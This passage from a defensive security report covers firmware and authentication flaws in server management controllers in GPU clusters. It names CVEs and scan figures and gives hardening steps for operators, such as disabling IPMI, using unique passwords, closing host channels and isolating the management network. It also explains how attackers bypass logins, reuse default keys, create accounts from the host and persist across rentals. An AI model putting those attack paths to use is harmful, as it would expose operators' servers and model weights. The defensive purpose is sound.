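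Some operators leave factory passwords in place. Moore found 694 HPE BMCs, at 84 organisations, still using the password from the factory label. All but 25 were iLO4 controllers. He found the factory password on 8.6% of iLO4 controllers, one of 4,185 iLO5 controllers and none of 2,342 iLO6 controllers. The low numbers for newer generations are weak evidence, because Moore searched only eight-digit factory passwords. HPE also uses a format with letters, and Lava's eight GPUs can apparently search that larger set in half a minute.

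Firmware updates do not change the password. Of the 694 controllers, 269 were running the last firmware HPE released for iLO4, so their administrators had maintained them without replacing the factory login. Moore also found at least 3,065 devices from other vendors with a default password that is printed in the manual and identical on every unit.

### The AMI MegaRAC bypass

A long password does not protect a BMC if an attacker can bypass the login check. CVE-2024-54085 allows this in MegaRAC, the AMI firmware that NVIDIA's researchers studied. Without a username or password, an attacker who can reach the web interface that handles Redfish can send a request with a forged header (a line of information at the top of a web request), and the BMC treats the request as coming from a user it has already authenticated. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC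 BMC software* gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. This was its third report on MegaRAC. The first, in December 2022, included a default login that gave full control through SSH, a standard remote command line. The second, in July 2023, included CVE-2023-34329, another login bypass that used a forged header. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes the 2025 work as building on that finding. An operator who had installed the 2023 fix therefore still had a BMC with much the same weakness.

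CVE-2024-54085 is the MegaRAC flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA listed it on 25 June 2025 and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence that attackers have used it, but a KEV entry does not identify the attackers or their victims. Moore cites the listing as evidence of exploitation but does not describe an incident. Somebody probably used the flaw against a real target, but nothing public shows whether that target was a GPU cluster.

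AMI sells its MegaRAC firmware to server makers, who adapt it and release it under their own names. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta among the companies that use it in some of their products. A fix from AMI reaches an operator only after the server maker builds it into an update, and installing that update means testing and downtime. The operator has to ask the maker of each server model whether it runs MegaRAC and which version contains the fix.

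Eclypsium found a little over 1,000 potentially vulnerable servers on the public internet, according to BeyondMachines. Many more are on private networks, where an attacker who already controls one machine can send the same request.

### Moore's search through 282 firmware versions

Researchers had found most of these flaws one product at a time. In July 2026 Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, used language models to look for them in the products of 40 vendors at once. The team collected 282 firmware versions, unpacked them and decompiled the machine code into something close to source code. Language models then read the result and recorded possible flaws, and each later pass tried to refute the earlier findings. The team tested the remaining leads on emulated BMCs, then on physical servers, and finally ran scans to count the affected devices in the field.

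The work took about a month and 38 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process. Half went to the scans and 6% to developing exploits. Moore also gave the same piece of HPE code to eight models and tracked twelve possible flaws. All eight models found the same six, including the IPMI hash, while two others turned up in the results of only one model.

Moore reports 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 vendors. Nine are critical, 14 are high and the other 100 are medium or lower. The team has drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Dell and the Chinese server maker H3C have the most findings, with 12 each, though the counts partly reflect where the team looked hardest.

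"Confirmed" is Moore's own label, and the team tested only some of the findings on real equipment. It had nine physical servers from two vendors and ran its own code in 15 cases. Moore also describes five convincing leads that turned out to be harmless. Three had reached a draft advisory before the team refuted them, and two of those drafts had gone to a vendor. Some of the 123 may also be refuted as the vendors examine them.

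The most important flaws here are in IPMI's login exchange. A BMC has to carry out the steps in order and track which user and password belong to each session. Moore found BMCs that accept steps out of order or with one missing, and then check the caller against leftover data or a built-in default key. Others mix up two sessions, so a low-privilege user gets administrator rights.

A related group of flaws affects sessions after login. The client and the BMC agree at the start to encrypt and authenticate their messages, but some BMCs later accept messages that are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker on the network can then insert commands into an administrator's session. Moore found this flaw in the firmware of three vendors.

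The remaining flaws, familiar from other kinds of software, include hardcoded keys and passwords, mishandled message lengths, and inputs that the BMC runs as commands. Several are in the Redfish and web interfaces, and one of those gives an attacker full control without a login. One Huawei firmware ships with a default key for SNMP, a device-monitoring protocol. The key gives administrator rights and still works after a password reset.

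Most of the findings require a valid login, but Moore counts four chains of flaws, in firmware from three vendors, that let an attacker without a login gain administrator access.

### What the scans counted

Moore's team scanned the public internet and analysed an anonymised sample of 130,448 management devices inside company networks. The sample came from customers of runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks, so it may not represent companies in general.

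Moore gave two talks on the results in August 2026, at Black Hat and at DEF CON, and each has its own measure of how many devices are easy to take over. The Black Hat measure is the share that an attacker can enter with no credential at all. The DEF CON measure, "trivial exploitation", also includes default and weak passwords. The two sets of slides give these figures:

| Devices and date | Black Hat: no credential needed | DEF CON: trivial exploitation |
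|---|---|---|
| Public internet, before the 2026 findings | 2.0% | 8% |
| Public internet, with them | 22.9% | 21% |
| Company networks, before the 2026 findings | 8.3% | 12% |
| Company networks, with them | 29.2% | 30% |

The two columns can't be combined, so subtracting one from the other would not give the share of weak passwords. The talks must have counted different sets of hosts or applied different rules, because the DEF CON definition is broader, yet its figure for the internet after the new findings is lower.

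In both talks the internet looks safer than company networks, partly because of honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. Moore classified 27,796 of the internet hosts (22%) as honeypots and did not test them, but left them in the denominator. Without them the Black Hat figure for the internet would be about 29%, the same as for company networks.

The hash leak is more common inside company networks. In the company sample in Moore's Black Hat slides, 61,817 of the 72,996 devices that answered IPMI (85%) returned a hash, compared with 46% on the internet. A leaked hash alone does not count as an easy takeover in either talk, because the attacker still has to find the password. Finding a ten-letter factory password takes an hour, so the 29% and 30% in the table understate the risk for operators that use such passwords.

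In the company sample, 40,205 devices listed cipher suite 0, an older setting, among the options they offered, but only 1,576 completed a login with it. A scanner that reads only the list will therefore greatly overstate how many devices accept it. Removing the option from the list is still worthwhile, since it takes no more effort than investigating each report.

### OpenBMC and Cisco

runZero announced in August that the findings affected eight product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. It is publishing the details in stages, as the time it has given each vendor to prepare a fix runs out.

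On 15 September 2026 Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain higher privileges. According to Network World's account of the DEF CON talk, one of the flaws makes the BMC respond to a deliberately invalid login request by using a default key instead of the user's password. That key is in OpenBMC's public source code, so an attacker can log in as any user.

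OpenBMC matters for GPU clusters because many companies build on it. Network World names Supermicro's newest generation, Intel, Google and NVIDIA's BlueField cards. A single GB200 rack has 36 BlueField BMCs. A flaw in the shared code can be present in all of these products at once. However, each company changes the code and switches features on or off, so the maker has to confirm how a flaw affects a particular product.

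Google's security researchers had found a similar flaw in OpenBMC in 2021. Its IPMI login code could let a caller without a password become an administrator. The flaw, CVE-2021-39296, had a severity score of 10.0. According to Moore, nobody else published a flaw in the IPMI protocol layer between 2013 and the 2026 study, which suggests that this code had received little attention.

Because OpenBMC is open source, its developers can publish a fix as soon as they have one. Each vendor then has to add it to its own firmware, as with AMI's fixes. In its August notice, runZero lists no fixed versions. It advises operators to watch each vendor's advisories and, until an update arrives, to limit access to trusted addresses and monitor the remaining routes. In practice, operators have to ask each vendor in writing whether the current firmware for each controller in their inventory contains the September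 fixes.

Some of the flaws the project found already had a fix. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, describes a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that gives a user with fewer rights full control of the BMC. The team found it during the study, but its CVE number dates from 2024. An operator who had kept up with Lenovo's updates would have been better off than one waiting for news of the 2026 findings.

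In 2026, Cisco's BMC, the Integrated Management Controller (IMC), had a flaw in how it handled requests to change a password (CVE-2026-20093). runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes how an attacker without a login can use it to change any user's password, including an administrator's, and then log in as that user. The flaw's severity score is 9.8. Another flaw, CVE-2026-20094, lets a user with read-only access run commands with full control of the IMC.

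Cisco had fixes ready when it disclosed the flaws. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported on 3 April that no attacker was known to have exploited the flaws and that updating was the only remedy. Standalone C-Series M6 servers need IMC version 4.3(6.260017), 6.0(2.260044) or later, and M5 servers need 4.3(2.260007).

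Few GPU clusters train models on Cisco's C-Series servers, but many data centres use Cisco appliances built on them. runZero's list of affected appliances includes Cisco's data-centre network controllers (APIC), Nexus Dashboard and the Secure Firewall Management Center, which are vulnerable if their IMC web page is reachable. These appliances belong in the inventory because an attacker who took over the machine that manages the firewalls could open a route to the compute trays.

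This kind of attack leaves a trace, because the real administrator's password stops working. Staff tend to reset a rejected BMC password and move on, but they should first check the BMC's log for a password change that none of them made.

### What to do, in order

Moore first recommends turning off IPMI over the network wherever the equipment allows it and using only Redfish. This removes the password hash exposure and most of the 2026 login flaws without relying on a vendor's patch. Network World advises operators to block IPMI on the network as well as in the BMC's settings, since a reset can restore an old setting. A scan of port 623 should then get no response from any controller. Any that still respond are often models that the cluster's management software does not configure.

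Turning IPMI off is still worthwhile even though Redfish has serious flaws too. The AMI bypass was in Redfish, the Cisco flaw was in a web interface, and Moore's internet scan found Redfish on 84,765 hosts, twice as many as IPMI. But vendors can fix those flaws, whereas IPMI exposes password hashes as long as it is on. Since most BMCs already run both protocols, turning IPMI off does not expose anything new. The operator still has to install Redfish updates quickly and restrict who can reach the port.

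Redfish also needs a proper certificate, so that the administrator's software can verify that it is connected to the right BMC before it sends a password. In Moore's internet scan, 24,604 devices still had the vendor's default certificate, and 13,669 had one whose private key anyone could extract from published firmware. An attacker on the same network who has that key can pose as the BMC and collect the password when an administrator logs in. Operators should install their own certificates and set their software to refuse any others.

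Moore recommends a unique username and a unique password for every device. Software should generate a password of 20 random letters and digits and set it during installation. A BMC starts accepting logins as soon as it has power, so a new server should get its password on a separate installation network before it joins the other servers on the out-of-band network.

A random username helps because a BMC has no password from which to compute a useful hash for a name that doesn't exist. But attackers can discover valid names. NVIDIA's team found them from response times, and Moore used models to find that HPE's iLO4 reveals them through its error codes. A long password is therefore a stronger defence, and the better choice for an operator who can manage only one of the two.

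This leaves the operator with thousands of different logins, more than 12,000 for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in rack-scale machines. Nobody can manage that many by hand, so they have to be kept in a password store that the management software can read. That makes the store one of the most valuable targets in the cluster, so it should not be on a server that ordinary administrators use for other work.

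Operators need to remove default accounts as well as default passwords. These defaults include empty usernames, vendors' service accounts, and the default keys or "community strings" that SNMP uses in place of a password. Moore's team got responses from 11,761 controllers using the SNMP string set at the factory. Where nobody uses SNMP, turning it off is simpler.

It helps to compare each BMC's accounts with the expected list every day. An attacker who gets in through a flaw like AMI's may well create an account to keep access after the operator installs the fix. The update does not remove that account, so a late patch should always come with an account check.

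Operators can check their controllers with OOBscan, Moore's free scanner, which tests for the hash leak, default passwords and many of the known flaws. By default it also tries a few logins, but one setting turns this off. It can carry out some of the login bypasses automatically. Attackers can download it too, so an operator should assume that anyone who reaches the out-of-band network can run these tests within minutes.

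### Where IPMI has to stay on

Some equipment does not support Redfish, and some older management software supports only IPMI. SecurityBrief reports Lava's view that stronger passwords alone do not solve the problem if IPMI is reachable from the internet. A long password helps much more on an isolated network, because it makes the hash useless to anyone who collects it.

The 20-character random password therefore matters most on these devices. Lava also recommends disabling IPMI 1.5, cipher suite 0, anonymous accounts and the NONE option, which means no authentication. Disabling these has no downside on modern equipment, though very old monitoring tools may stop working, which helps identify them.

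IPMI and Redfish should use separate accounts. On machines where the two protocols share accounts, such as the DGX B300, a password recovered from an IPMI hash also works for Redfish. A tool that only reads temperatures should have an account with the lowest privilege that still works. Moore found that some BMCs let a low-privilege user become an administrator, so restricting privileges limits the damage without preventing it.

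The operator should also let only the management servers reach port 623. The BMC does not record requests for a hash, so the operator has to look for them in network traffic. On an out-of-band network where only a few known machines are supposed to send IPMI commands, even one packet to port 623 from any other address is reason to investigate immediately. Changing the passwords of the BMCs that the packet reached makes any hash the sender collected useless.

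## Blocking the path from a server to its own BMC

On many servers, software with full administrator rights on the host ("root" on Linux) can also command the BMC through the host interface, without a BMC password. Long passwords do not prevent this, and neither do network restrictions, because the commands stay inside the server.

A customer who rents a whole server in a GPU cluster has root on it, and an intruder may gain root through a flaw in the operating system. A training job normally runs with fewer rights, often inside a container, but a compromised job may break out and become root. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that an attacker would first have to escape the virtual machine, but could then reach the firmware underneath every other customer on the same server.

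Someone with root on a node can already read any weights that node uses. Controlling the BMC as well lets them keep their access after the operating system is wiped, so they can wait for the next model to be loaded. A customer could use this to get at the weights of whoever rents the server next. Controlling the BMC may also let an attacker reach other BMCs.

### The IPMI channel and automatic logins

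IPMI's standard host interface is a channel on the server's main board, usually of a type called KCS (keyboard controller style). An IPMI command from the network normally belongs to a session, which has the privilege level of the user who logged in. A KCS command has no session, so OpenBMC treats its sender as an administrator, according to Moore. Root on the host can therefore rename BMC users, set their passwords and change their rights. An attacker could create an account this way, then log in with it over the network weeks later.

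This design suits a server with one owner, because the same person administers the host and the BMC. It also lets an administrator who has lost the BMC password regain access. The design fails when one party uses the host and another is responsible for the BMC, as in a rented cluster.

The channel also accepts firmware updates without a login. Eclypsium notes that only the BMC's own check of the update's signature therefore stops unauthorized code from running on it. In 2019, some BMCs did not make that check, and on those that did, an attacker could use firmware flaws to bypass it.

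HPE's iLO4 has a second channel, a mailbox called CHIF, with a feature HPE named AutoLogin. Moore found that a root process on the host can use it to manage the iLO without a BMC password, because the iLO trusts any request from the mailbox. His evidence is from iLO4, an old generation that few AI clusters use, so operators with newer HPE servers need to test their own.

The internal network link between host and BMC usually requires a login, but its traffic does not pass through a switch, so the out-of-band network's firewall rules do not apply. If the BMC accepts IPMI on this link, an attacker with root on the host can collect password hashes. A Redfish login flaw can be exploited from the host as easily as from the network. Operators who turn off IPMI on the management port should check that it is also off on the internal link.

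### The bridges in ASPEED chips

In January 2019, engineers disclosed that two widely used BMC chips from ASPEED, the AST2400 and AST2500, contain hardware bridges that give the host direct access to the BMC's memory. They nicknamed the flaw (CVE-2019-6260) Pantsdown. The disclosure, *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), credits Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, Jeremy Kerr, Russell Currey and Stewart Smith with the discovery.

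The bridges bypass the BMC's software, so it cannot check or refuse access. With root on the host, an attacker can copy or replace the BMC's firmware, read and change its memory, or stop it until someone disconnects the server's mains power. The researchers who found the flaw warn that replaced firmware is probably hard to detect on a BMC without secure boot. Because the flaw comes from the chip, it affected OpenBMC as well as AMI's and Supermicro's firmware.

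ASPEED built the bridges on purpose, so that engineers could recover a BMC during development and so that a host could drive a BMC chip with no firmware of its own. Closing them therefore has a price, which differs from one to the next:

| Interface | At power-on | Finders' risk rating | How firmware closes it | Cost or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLPC2AHB, over a slow bus on the main board | Open | High | Stop the chip answering at its Super I/O addresses | The host can no longer configure serial ports, wake-up events or its mailbox to the BMC. A simpler setting blocks writing but leaves reading possible |
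| P2A, through the BMC's graphics device | Open | Medium | Change a setting in the BMC's control unit | The finders list none |
| X-DMA, the chip's memory-copying engine | Open | High on AST2400, low on AST2500 | Limit it to graphics memory when the BMC starts | ASPEED's standard start-up code does this only on the AST2500 |
| Debug serial port | Open | Low | Change a setting in the BMC's control unit | The host cannot reach it, but a console server wired to it can expose it to the network |
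| LPC2AHB | Closed | Low | Leave it closed | OpenPOWER servers use it to give the host its boot flash |
| P2A, through the BMC's own PCIe device | Closed | Low | Leave it closed | It reaches only parts of the BMC's memory |

Restarting the BMC can reopen bridges that the firmware has closed. One of the chip's resets, called "System Reset", restores every bridge that is open at power-on, and these stay open until the firmware closes them again. Since a host can generally restart its BMC through IPMI, an attacker might be able to reopen them deliberately. The people who found the problem rate the risk as low because few makers would choose this reset for ordinary restarts. Makers can avoid the problem by using the "SOC Reset" instead.

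The entry *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. That score is for flaws that anyone on a network can exploit, but an attacker usually needs root on the host to exploit this one. The researchers who found it acknowledge a debate about whether it is local or remote, which depends on whether the link between host and BMC counts as a network. The distinction hardly matters for a provider that rents out whole servers, because every customer has root.

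Repairs were slow and uneven. A fix can require changes to both the BMC's firmware and the host's. OpenBMC's developers made their fix optional for each server model, since only the people who maintain a model know which bridges it needs. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledged the flaw and promised information on fixes once ASPEED had them. Moore notes that affected parts kept shipping for years. The researchers who found the flaw had not examined other chips, so their disclosure does not show that ASPEED's newer AST2600 is safe.

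### From the BMC to the GPU board

CVE-2025-23337 could let a BMC administrator take over the HMC. NVIDIA's description, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists code execution, information disclosure and data tampering among the possible results. The flaw affects firmware versions 1.2 for GB200, 0.8 for GB300 and 0.6 for B300. CISA's assessment, made within two days of publication, recorded no exploitation.

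NVIDIA scored the flaw 6.7 (medium), assuming the attacker already has high privileges. On a server whose host interface treats root as a BMC administrator, anyone with root on the host meets that condition. A customer with root on such a server could go from the host to the BMC and then to the GPU board's controller, using this flaw only for the last step. Operators should treat the update as urgent wherever the host interface is open.

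The previous generation had nearly the same problem. GCVE (2025) describes CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards, in almost identical wording. heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that NVIDIA fixed it in HGX version 1.6.0 and that nobody had reported attacks. A fault that appears in two successive generations may well appear in a third, so it is worth asking NVIDIA about the boundary between BMC and HMC whenever a new board arrives.

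### Commands through the provisioning software

Some users can reach a BMC without root on its host. Ironic, part of the open-source cloud software OpenStack, holds the BMC logins for physical servers so that it can install operating systems on them and switch them on and off. Its send_raw function passes any IPMI command to a BMC.

OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports that one way of calling that function was restricted to system administrators, but other ways lacked that restriction. A user with permission to deploy a node directly through Ironic could include a raw command in the deployment steps, and the node's BMC would receive it. A user with permission to start manual cleaning or servicing with their own steps could do the same. Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found the flaw, CVE-2026-54423, which OpenStack published on 8 July 2026.

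Closing the host interface does not stop this attack, because the commands come from the provisioning server and use its login. The flaw has existed since Ironic 22.1.0 and is fixed in versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1. OpenStack will not issue new releases from its bugfix branches, so operators running those branches have to apply the patch from the source code.

The patch blocks send_raw in certain provisioning methods, and OpenStack warns that it may break existing workflows. Some operators use raw commands for settings that have no standard command, such as fan behaviour on a particular server model. Before updating, they should list those uses and move them to steps that only administrators can run. Operators of other provisioning software, including in-house tools, should check whether the software passes users' commands to a BMC under the software's own login.

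### Firmware left behind on a rented server

In 2018, Eclypsium tested whether a change to a rented server's BMC would remain after the rental ended. It used IBM's SoftLayer cloud, which rented out whole physical servers, including Supermicro machines that Eclypsium already knew to be vulnerable. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a server, confirmed that its BMC ran the latest available firmware, and noted its serial numbers. They then installed a copy of that firmware with one bit harmlessly changed inside a comment in a text file, and added a BMC account with administrator rights. After returning the server, they placed more orders from a different user account until they got the same machine back. Their choice of a data centre that seemed to have few servers of that type made this easier. Large GPU servers may also come from small pools.

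IBM's clean-up had removed the added account but left the altered firmware, which a provider who checked only the list of accounts would have missed. The BMC's logs and root password were also unchanged, so a former customer who had learned the password could have used it again, and a new customer could have read traces of the previous customer's activity.

The test showed that a customer could write to the BMC's firmware and that the change remained when the server passed to the next customer. It covered one server and a harmless change, so it does not show that anyone was spying on IBM's customers. IBM called the issue low severity, while Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, scored it at 9.3. The higher score is the more sensible guide for servers that hold model weights, because the next customer cannot see the change or know who rented the server before.

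In a response quoted in The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019), IBM said that it now reflashed every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, even if the BMC reported current firmware. It also erased the logs and generated new passwords, and said it had found no sign of malicious use. Eclypsium had first written to IBM in September 2018, and IBM published its response on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium's report. Tech Monitor reported Eclypsium's claim that it still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February, but IBM may not have reflashed that server yet.

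### Closing the channels and paying for it

The strongest control is to disable the host interface in the BMC's own settings. Where a server has this setting, root on the host cannot reverse it without a BMC login. Moore ranks disabling the interface second among his recommendations, after turning off IPMI on the network, and reports that companies that rent out physical servers already disable the KCS channel.

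Blocking the channel disrupts software that runs on the host. Monitoring agents can no longer use it to read temperatures, fan speeds and hardware errors, and update tools that run inside the operating system stop working. Administrators can no longer set the BMC's network address from the host, and recovering from a lost BMC password may require a technician at the rack. Much of this work can move to the management servers, which can read the same sensors over Redfish. Clusters that use NVIDIA's Base Command Manager already update firmware through the BMCs, so blocking the channel disrupts them less.

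As a compromise, OpenBMC has an optional filter that accepts only listed commands from the host, so an operator can allow sensor readings and refuse account changes, updates and restarts. The server's maker has to include the filter in the firmware. It applies only to the IPMI host channel, so it does not block access through the ASPEED bridges.

Lenovo's XCC lets the operator lower the privilege level of the host channel instead. This is simpler, but a low level may still include commands that do damage, so a list is better where both options exist. Moore found that the firmware on HPE's iLO4 and iLO5 requires only the ordinary User level for a command that permanently rewrites the identity data of the server's memory modules.

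Moore also recommends blocking the host's drivers for IPMI and for HPE's mailbox. This stops ordinary programs from using the channels, but because the block is set on the host, root can reverse it and a customer can remove it by installing a different operating system. It makes sense as an addition to the setting in the BMC on servers where the operator controls the operating system.

The network company Cloudflare keeps its host interface in use. *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* (Chamorro and Weekly) describes how a vendor told the company of serious flaws in BMC software it used, including the ASPEED bridges on a Quanta server, the QuantaGrid D52B. Only some firmware versions in Cloudflare's fleet were vulnerable. The company tested a patch from Quanta, installed it on the affected BMCs, and asked its other manufacturers to confirm that their firmware was not vulnerable.

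Cloudflare limits which applications on the host can contact the BMC, so updates, logging and monitoring can still run from the host. It also disables the BMCs' default accounts and records logins, power changes and firmware updates. The logs showed no malicious activity. Chamorro and Weekly do not explain how Cloudflare enforces the limit on applications. If the host's operating system enforces it, an intruder with root could remove it, so an operator who copies this approach also needs a control in the BMC. A provider whose customers have root cannot rely on such a limit at all.

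The operator has to ask the maker of each server model which ASPEED bridges the firmware closes and whether they stay closed when the BMC restarts. It isn't enough for the maker to say that CVE-2019-6260 is "fixed", because the simplest setting for iLPC2AHB leaves the BMC's memory readable.

### Clearing a server between users

Even with the channels closed, a provider should assume that the previous customer found a way into the BMC. When a provider takes a server back, Eclypsium advises checking the firmware for changes, reflashing it, deleting the logs and changing the passwords. The provider should copy the logs to another machine before deleting them, since they may be the only evidence of what the last customer did.

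Providers should send the new firmware over the out-of-band network, because the last customer controlled the host. They have to clear the UEFI firmware and every controller in the server, including the HMC and any BlueField BMCs. They also need proof from outside the BMC that the reflash worked, because malicious firmware can fake an update. A factory reset may switch the host interface back on, so the provider should reapply its own settings before the next customer gets the machine.

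The main drawback of clearing is the time it takes. If it took half an hour, that would equal 0.07% of a 30-day rental but 25% of a two-hour one. A lab that runs thousands of short jobs on its own servers cannot do this after each job. It can instead clear a server when moving it from less trusted work, such as testing outside code, to work with valuable weights, and compare accounts and firmware versions daily in between.

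Eclypsium also tells customers to inspect the firmware of a newly rented server and consider reflashing it themselves. That advice conflicts with closing the host interface, because a customer who can reflash the BMC can also plant malicious code in it. The provider should keep the interface closed and give customers a signed report of the firmware instead.

### An acceptance test

Settings pages and vendors' assurances are weak evidence that the path is closed. The operator can test it on one server of each model that holds no valuable data and has the same firmware and settings as the rest of the cluster. If the path is closed, a request from root on that server to change the BMC's accounts will fail.

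The tester first records the list of accounts from a management server. The tester then uses the ordinary administration tools on the host to request a new, clearly labelled test account, without giving a BMC password. The test has to cover the IPMI channel, the internal network link and any vendor mailbox. Other requests are worth trying at the same time:

| Request from root on the test server | Result required |
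|---|---|
| Create a BMC account, or change a password | Refused on every channel |
| Install the maker's current BMC firmware again | Refused |
| Restart the BMC | Refused |
| Read a temperature | Refused if the channel is off; allowed if a list permits it |
| Check the ASPEED bridges with the maker's test tool | All closed, including during a BMC restart that the operator orders |

If the host's operating system has no IPMI driver, the request fails before reaching the BMC, which can make the path look blocked even if it isn't. The tester should install the drivers first, as an attacker with root would. Sending the same account request from the management server with an administrator's login is also a useful check, since it should succeed there. If it fails, the request itself was probably faulty.

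Afterwards, the tester compares the BMC's accounts with the original list, because a BMC may return an error and still make the change. If there is a new account, the operator should treat root on any server of that model as equivalent to a BMC administrator login, and keep untrusted users off those servers until a fix passes the same test. The operator should repeat the test after every BMC firmware update and factory reset, since either can restore the maker's default settings.

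## Building and testing the out-of-band network

Closing the host interface stops software on a server from commanding its own BMC. The out-of-band network determines who else can reach that BMC, and how many other controllers an attacker can reach after taking one over. The network's operator has to choose which port each BMC uses, decide which controllers can communicate with each other, and build a secured entry point for administrators.

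### A dedicated port or one shared with the host

A dedicated port gives the BMC its own cable and switch port, so the operator can write access rules for the BMC alone. With a shared port, the BMC's traffic goes through the host's network card, which connects to the BMC over an internal link called NC-SI. The card uses MAC addresses and VLANs, virtual networks that separate groups of devices on the same switches, to identify which incoming packets to pass to the BMC.

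When a BMC shares the server's network port, the server's access rules also apply to the BMC, so a rule that lets outsiders reach the server over HTTPS may let them reach the BMC's web page. Moore notes that the same BMC chip supports both shared and dedicated ports, so a server with a management socket may not be using it.

A shared port can expose a BMC by accident. According to Network World, a BMC whose configuration resets or fails a checksum can request a new address on whatever network the port connects to. It does this through DHCP, the service that assigns network addresses. If that network faces the internet, the BMC is exposed to the internet too, possibly with its factory password. Supermicro's *Security Best Practices for managing servers with BMC features enabled in Datacenters* (2022) describes the same danger of unwanted access from the internet or from inside the company.

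Dell advises operators who must use the host's ports for management to separate that traffic with a VLAN. This helps, but the BMC stores its own VLAN setting, so a reset that changes its address may also remove it from the VLAN.

An attacker can move a BMC to the shared port. According to Moore, the IPMI command for this requires an Administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers, but only an Operator account on Huawei servers. Root access on the host may be enough if the host interface is open.

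Operators should therefore set every BMC to use only its dedicated port, and block BMCs from the ordinary network. DHCP servers on other networks can ignore requests from the BMC MAC addresses in the inventory, and switches can block those addresses and raise an alert. Operators should also check for a failover setting that moves the BMC to the host's port when the dedicated port loses its connection. With failover on, a technician who unplugs the wrong cable can put a BMC on the ordinary network.

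Shared ports are more likely on the ordinary servers around the GPUs, such as login and monitoring servers, than on NVIDIA's GPU servers. An attacker could start from any of them.

### Separate switches or a virtual network

DISA's *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017), from the US Defense Department's IT agency, illustrates three ways to separate management traffic: a physically separate network, a management VLAN, and controls that isolate management traffic sent in-band, over the same network as other traffic. NVIDIA's GB200 reference design is closest to the management VLAN, because its management switches connect to larger switches that also carry storage traffic.

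Physical separation needs a second set of those larger switches. With it, a mistake on a storage switch cannot join the two networks, and an attacker who takes over that switch does not gain a path to every BMC. If the networks share switches and those switches fail, administrators also lose the out-of-band network when they need it to repair the servers. For a cluster that holds valuable weights, the extra switches are worth buying because they cost little compared with the GPUs.

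### One compromised BMC among 1,250

Separating management traffic from other traffic does not separate the BMCs from each other. In a cluster with 1,250 servers, the number of BMCs that an attacker can reach from one of them depends on how the operator divides the network:

| Design | Other BMCs within reach of one compromised BMC | Pairs of BMCs that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| One flat network | 1,249 | 780,625 |
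| 25 groups of 50 | 49 | 30,625 |
| Each BMC isolated | 0 (only the gateway) | 0 |

If the servers are DGX B300s, an attacker on a flat network could also reach the BMCs of their BlueField cards, for a total of 3,749 other controllers, plus the power shelves and switches.

All 1,250 servers in a GPU cluster may be the same model with the same firmware. An office building has many models of server, and a flaw in one may be absent from the next. On a flat network in a GPU cluster, an attacker who got into one BMC through a login flaw can probably use the same flaw to get into the other 1,249.

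Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network's layout allows it, because login flaws remain reachable from any machine on the same segment. He ranks this fifth among his controls, below turning off IPMI and setting unique passwords. In a cluster of identical servers it should rank higher, since it also limits the damage from unpublished flaws.

Isolating the BMC network also hides information that is useful to attackers. In Moore's study, 11,269 controllers returned a table of their network neighbours to anyone who used the factory SNMP string, and some HPE controllers published their server's address without a login. Moore used such sources to match 2,758 controllers to the servers they manage, and only four of those matches needed a valid login. An attacker on a flat network could use the same method to find the BMCs of the storage and management servers.

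### What isolation costs and how it fails

A network has at most 4,094 usable VLAN numbers. That is enough to give each of 1,250 BMCs its own VLAN, and just enough for the 3,750 controllers in the servers, but not for the roughly 7,500 out-of-band connections the whole cluster may have. Larger clusters can use port isolation instead, often sold as "private VLANs". Many devices then share one VLAN number, but the switch lets each port exchange traffic only with the port that leads to the gateway.

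The equipment usually supports this already, so the main cost is labour. At two minutes per port, configuring 3,750 ports by hand would take 125 hours, and a 1% error rate would leave about 37 of them wrong. Software should generate the configuration from the inventory and compare it every day with what the switches are running. When a technician moves a server to another port, the inventory has to change as well, or the server's BMC becomes unreachable.

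Some management tools find new devices by listening for announcements on the local network. Isolation blocks these announcements, so administrators have to add devices from the inventory. Some power or cooling controllers may also need to communicate with each other, so the operator should ask the rack's vendor before isolating them.

Isolation can fail without any visible sign, because everything the administrators use still works. These are the faults to look for:

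- The gateway forwards traffic between BMCs. The switch blocks the direct path, but a BMC can still send a packet for another BMC to the gateway, which may pass it on if it also acts as the network's router. The gateway needs its own rule against this.
- Isolation applies only within each switch. NVIDIA's parts list suggests about 320 out-of-band switches for a cluster of this size, so a BMC might be unable to reach its neighbour in the rack but able to reach thousands of controllers elsewhere.
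- The rules cover only IPv4, while the BMCs also accept IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.
- A replacement switch starts with its factory settings, which normally let all ports communicate.
- An engineer opens a path to solve a problem and never closes it.

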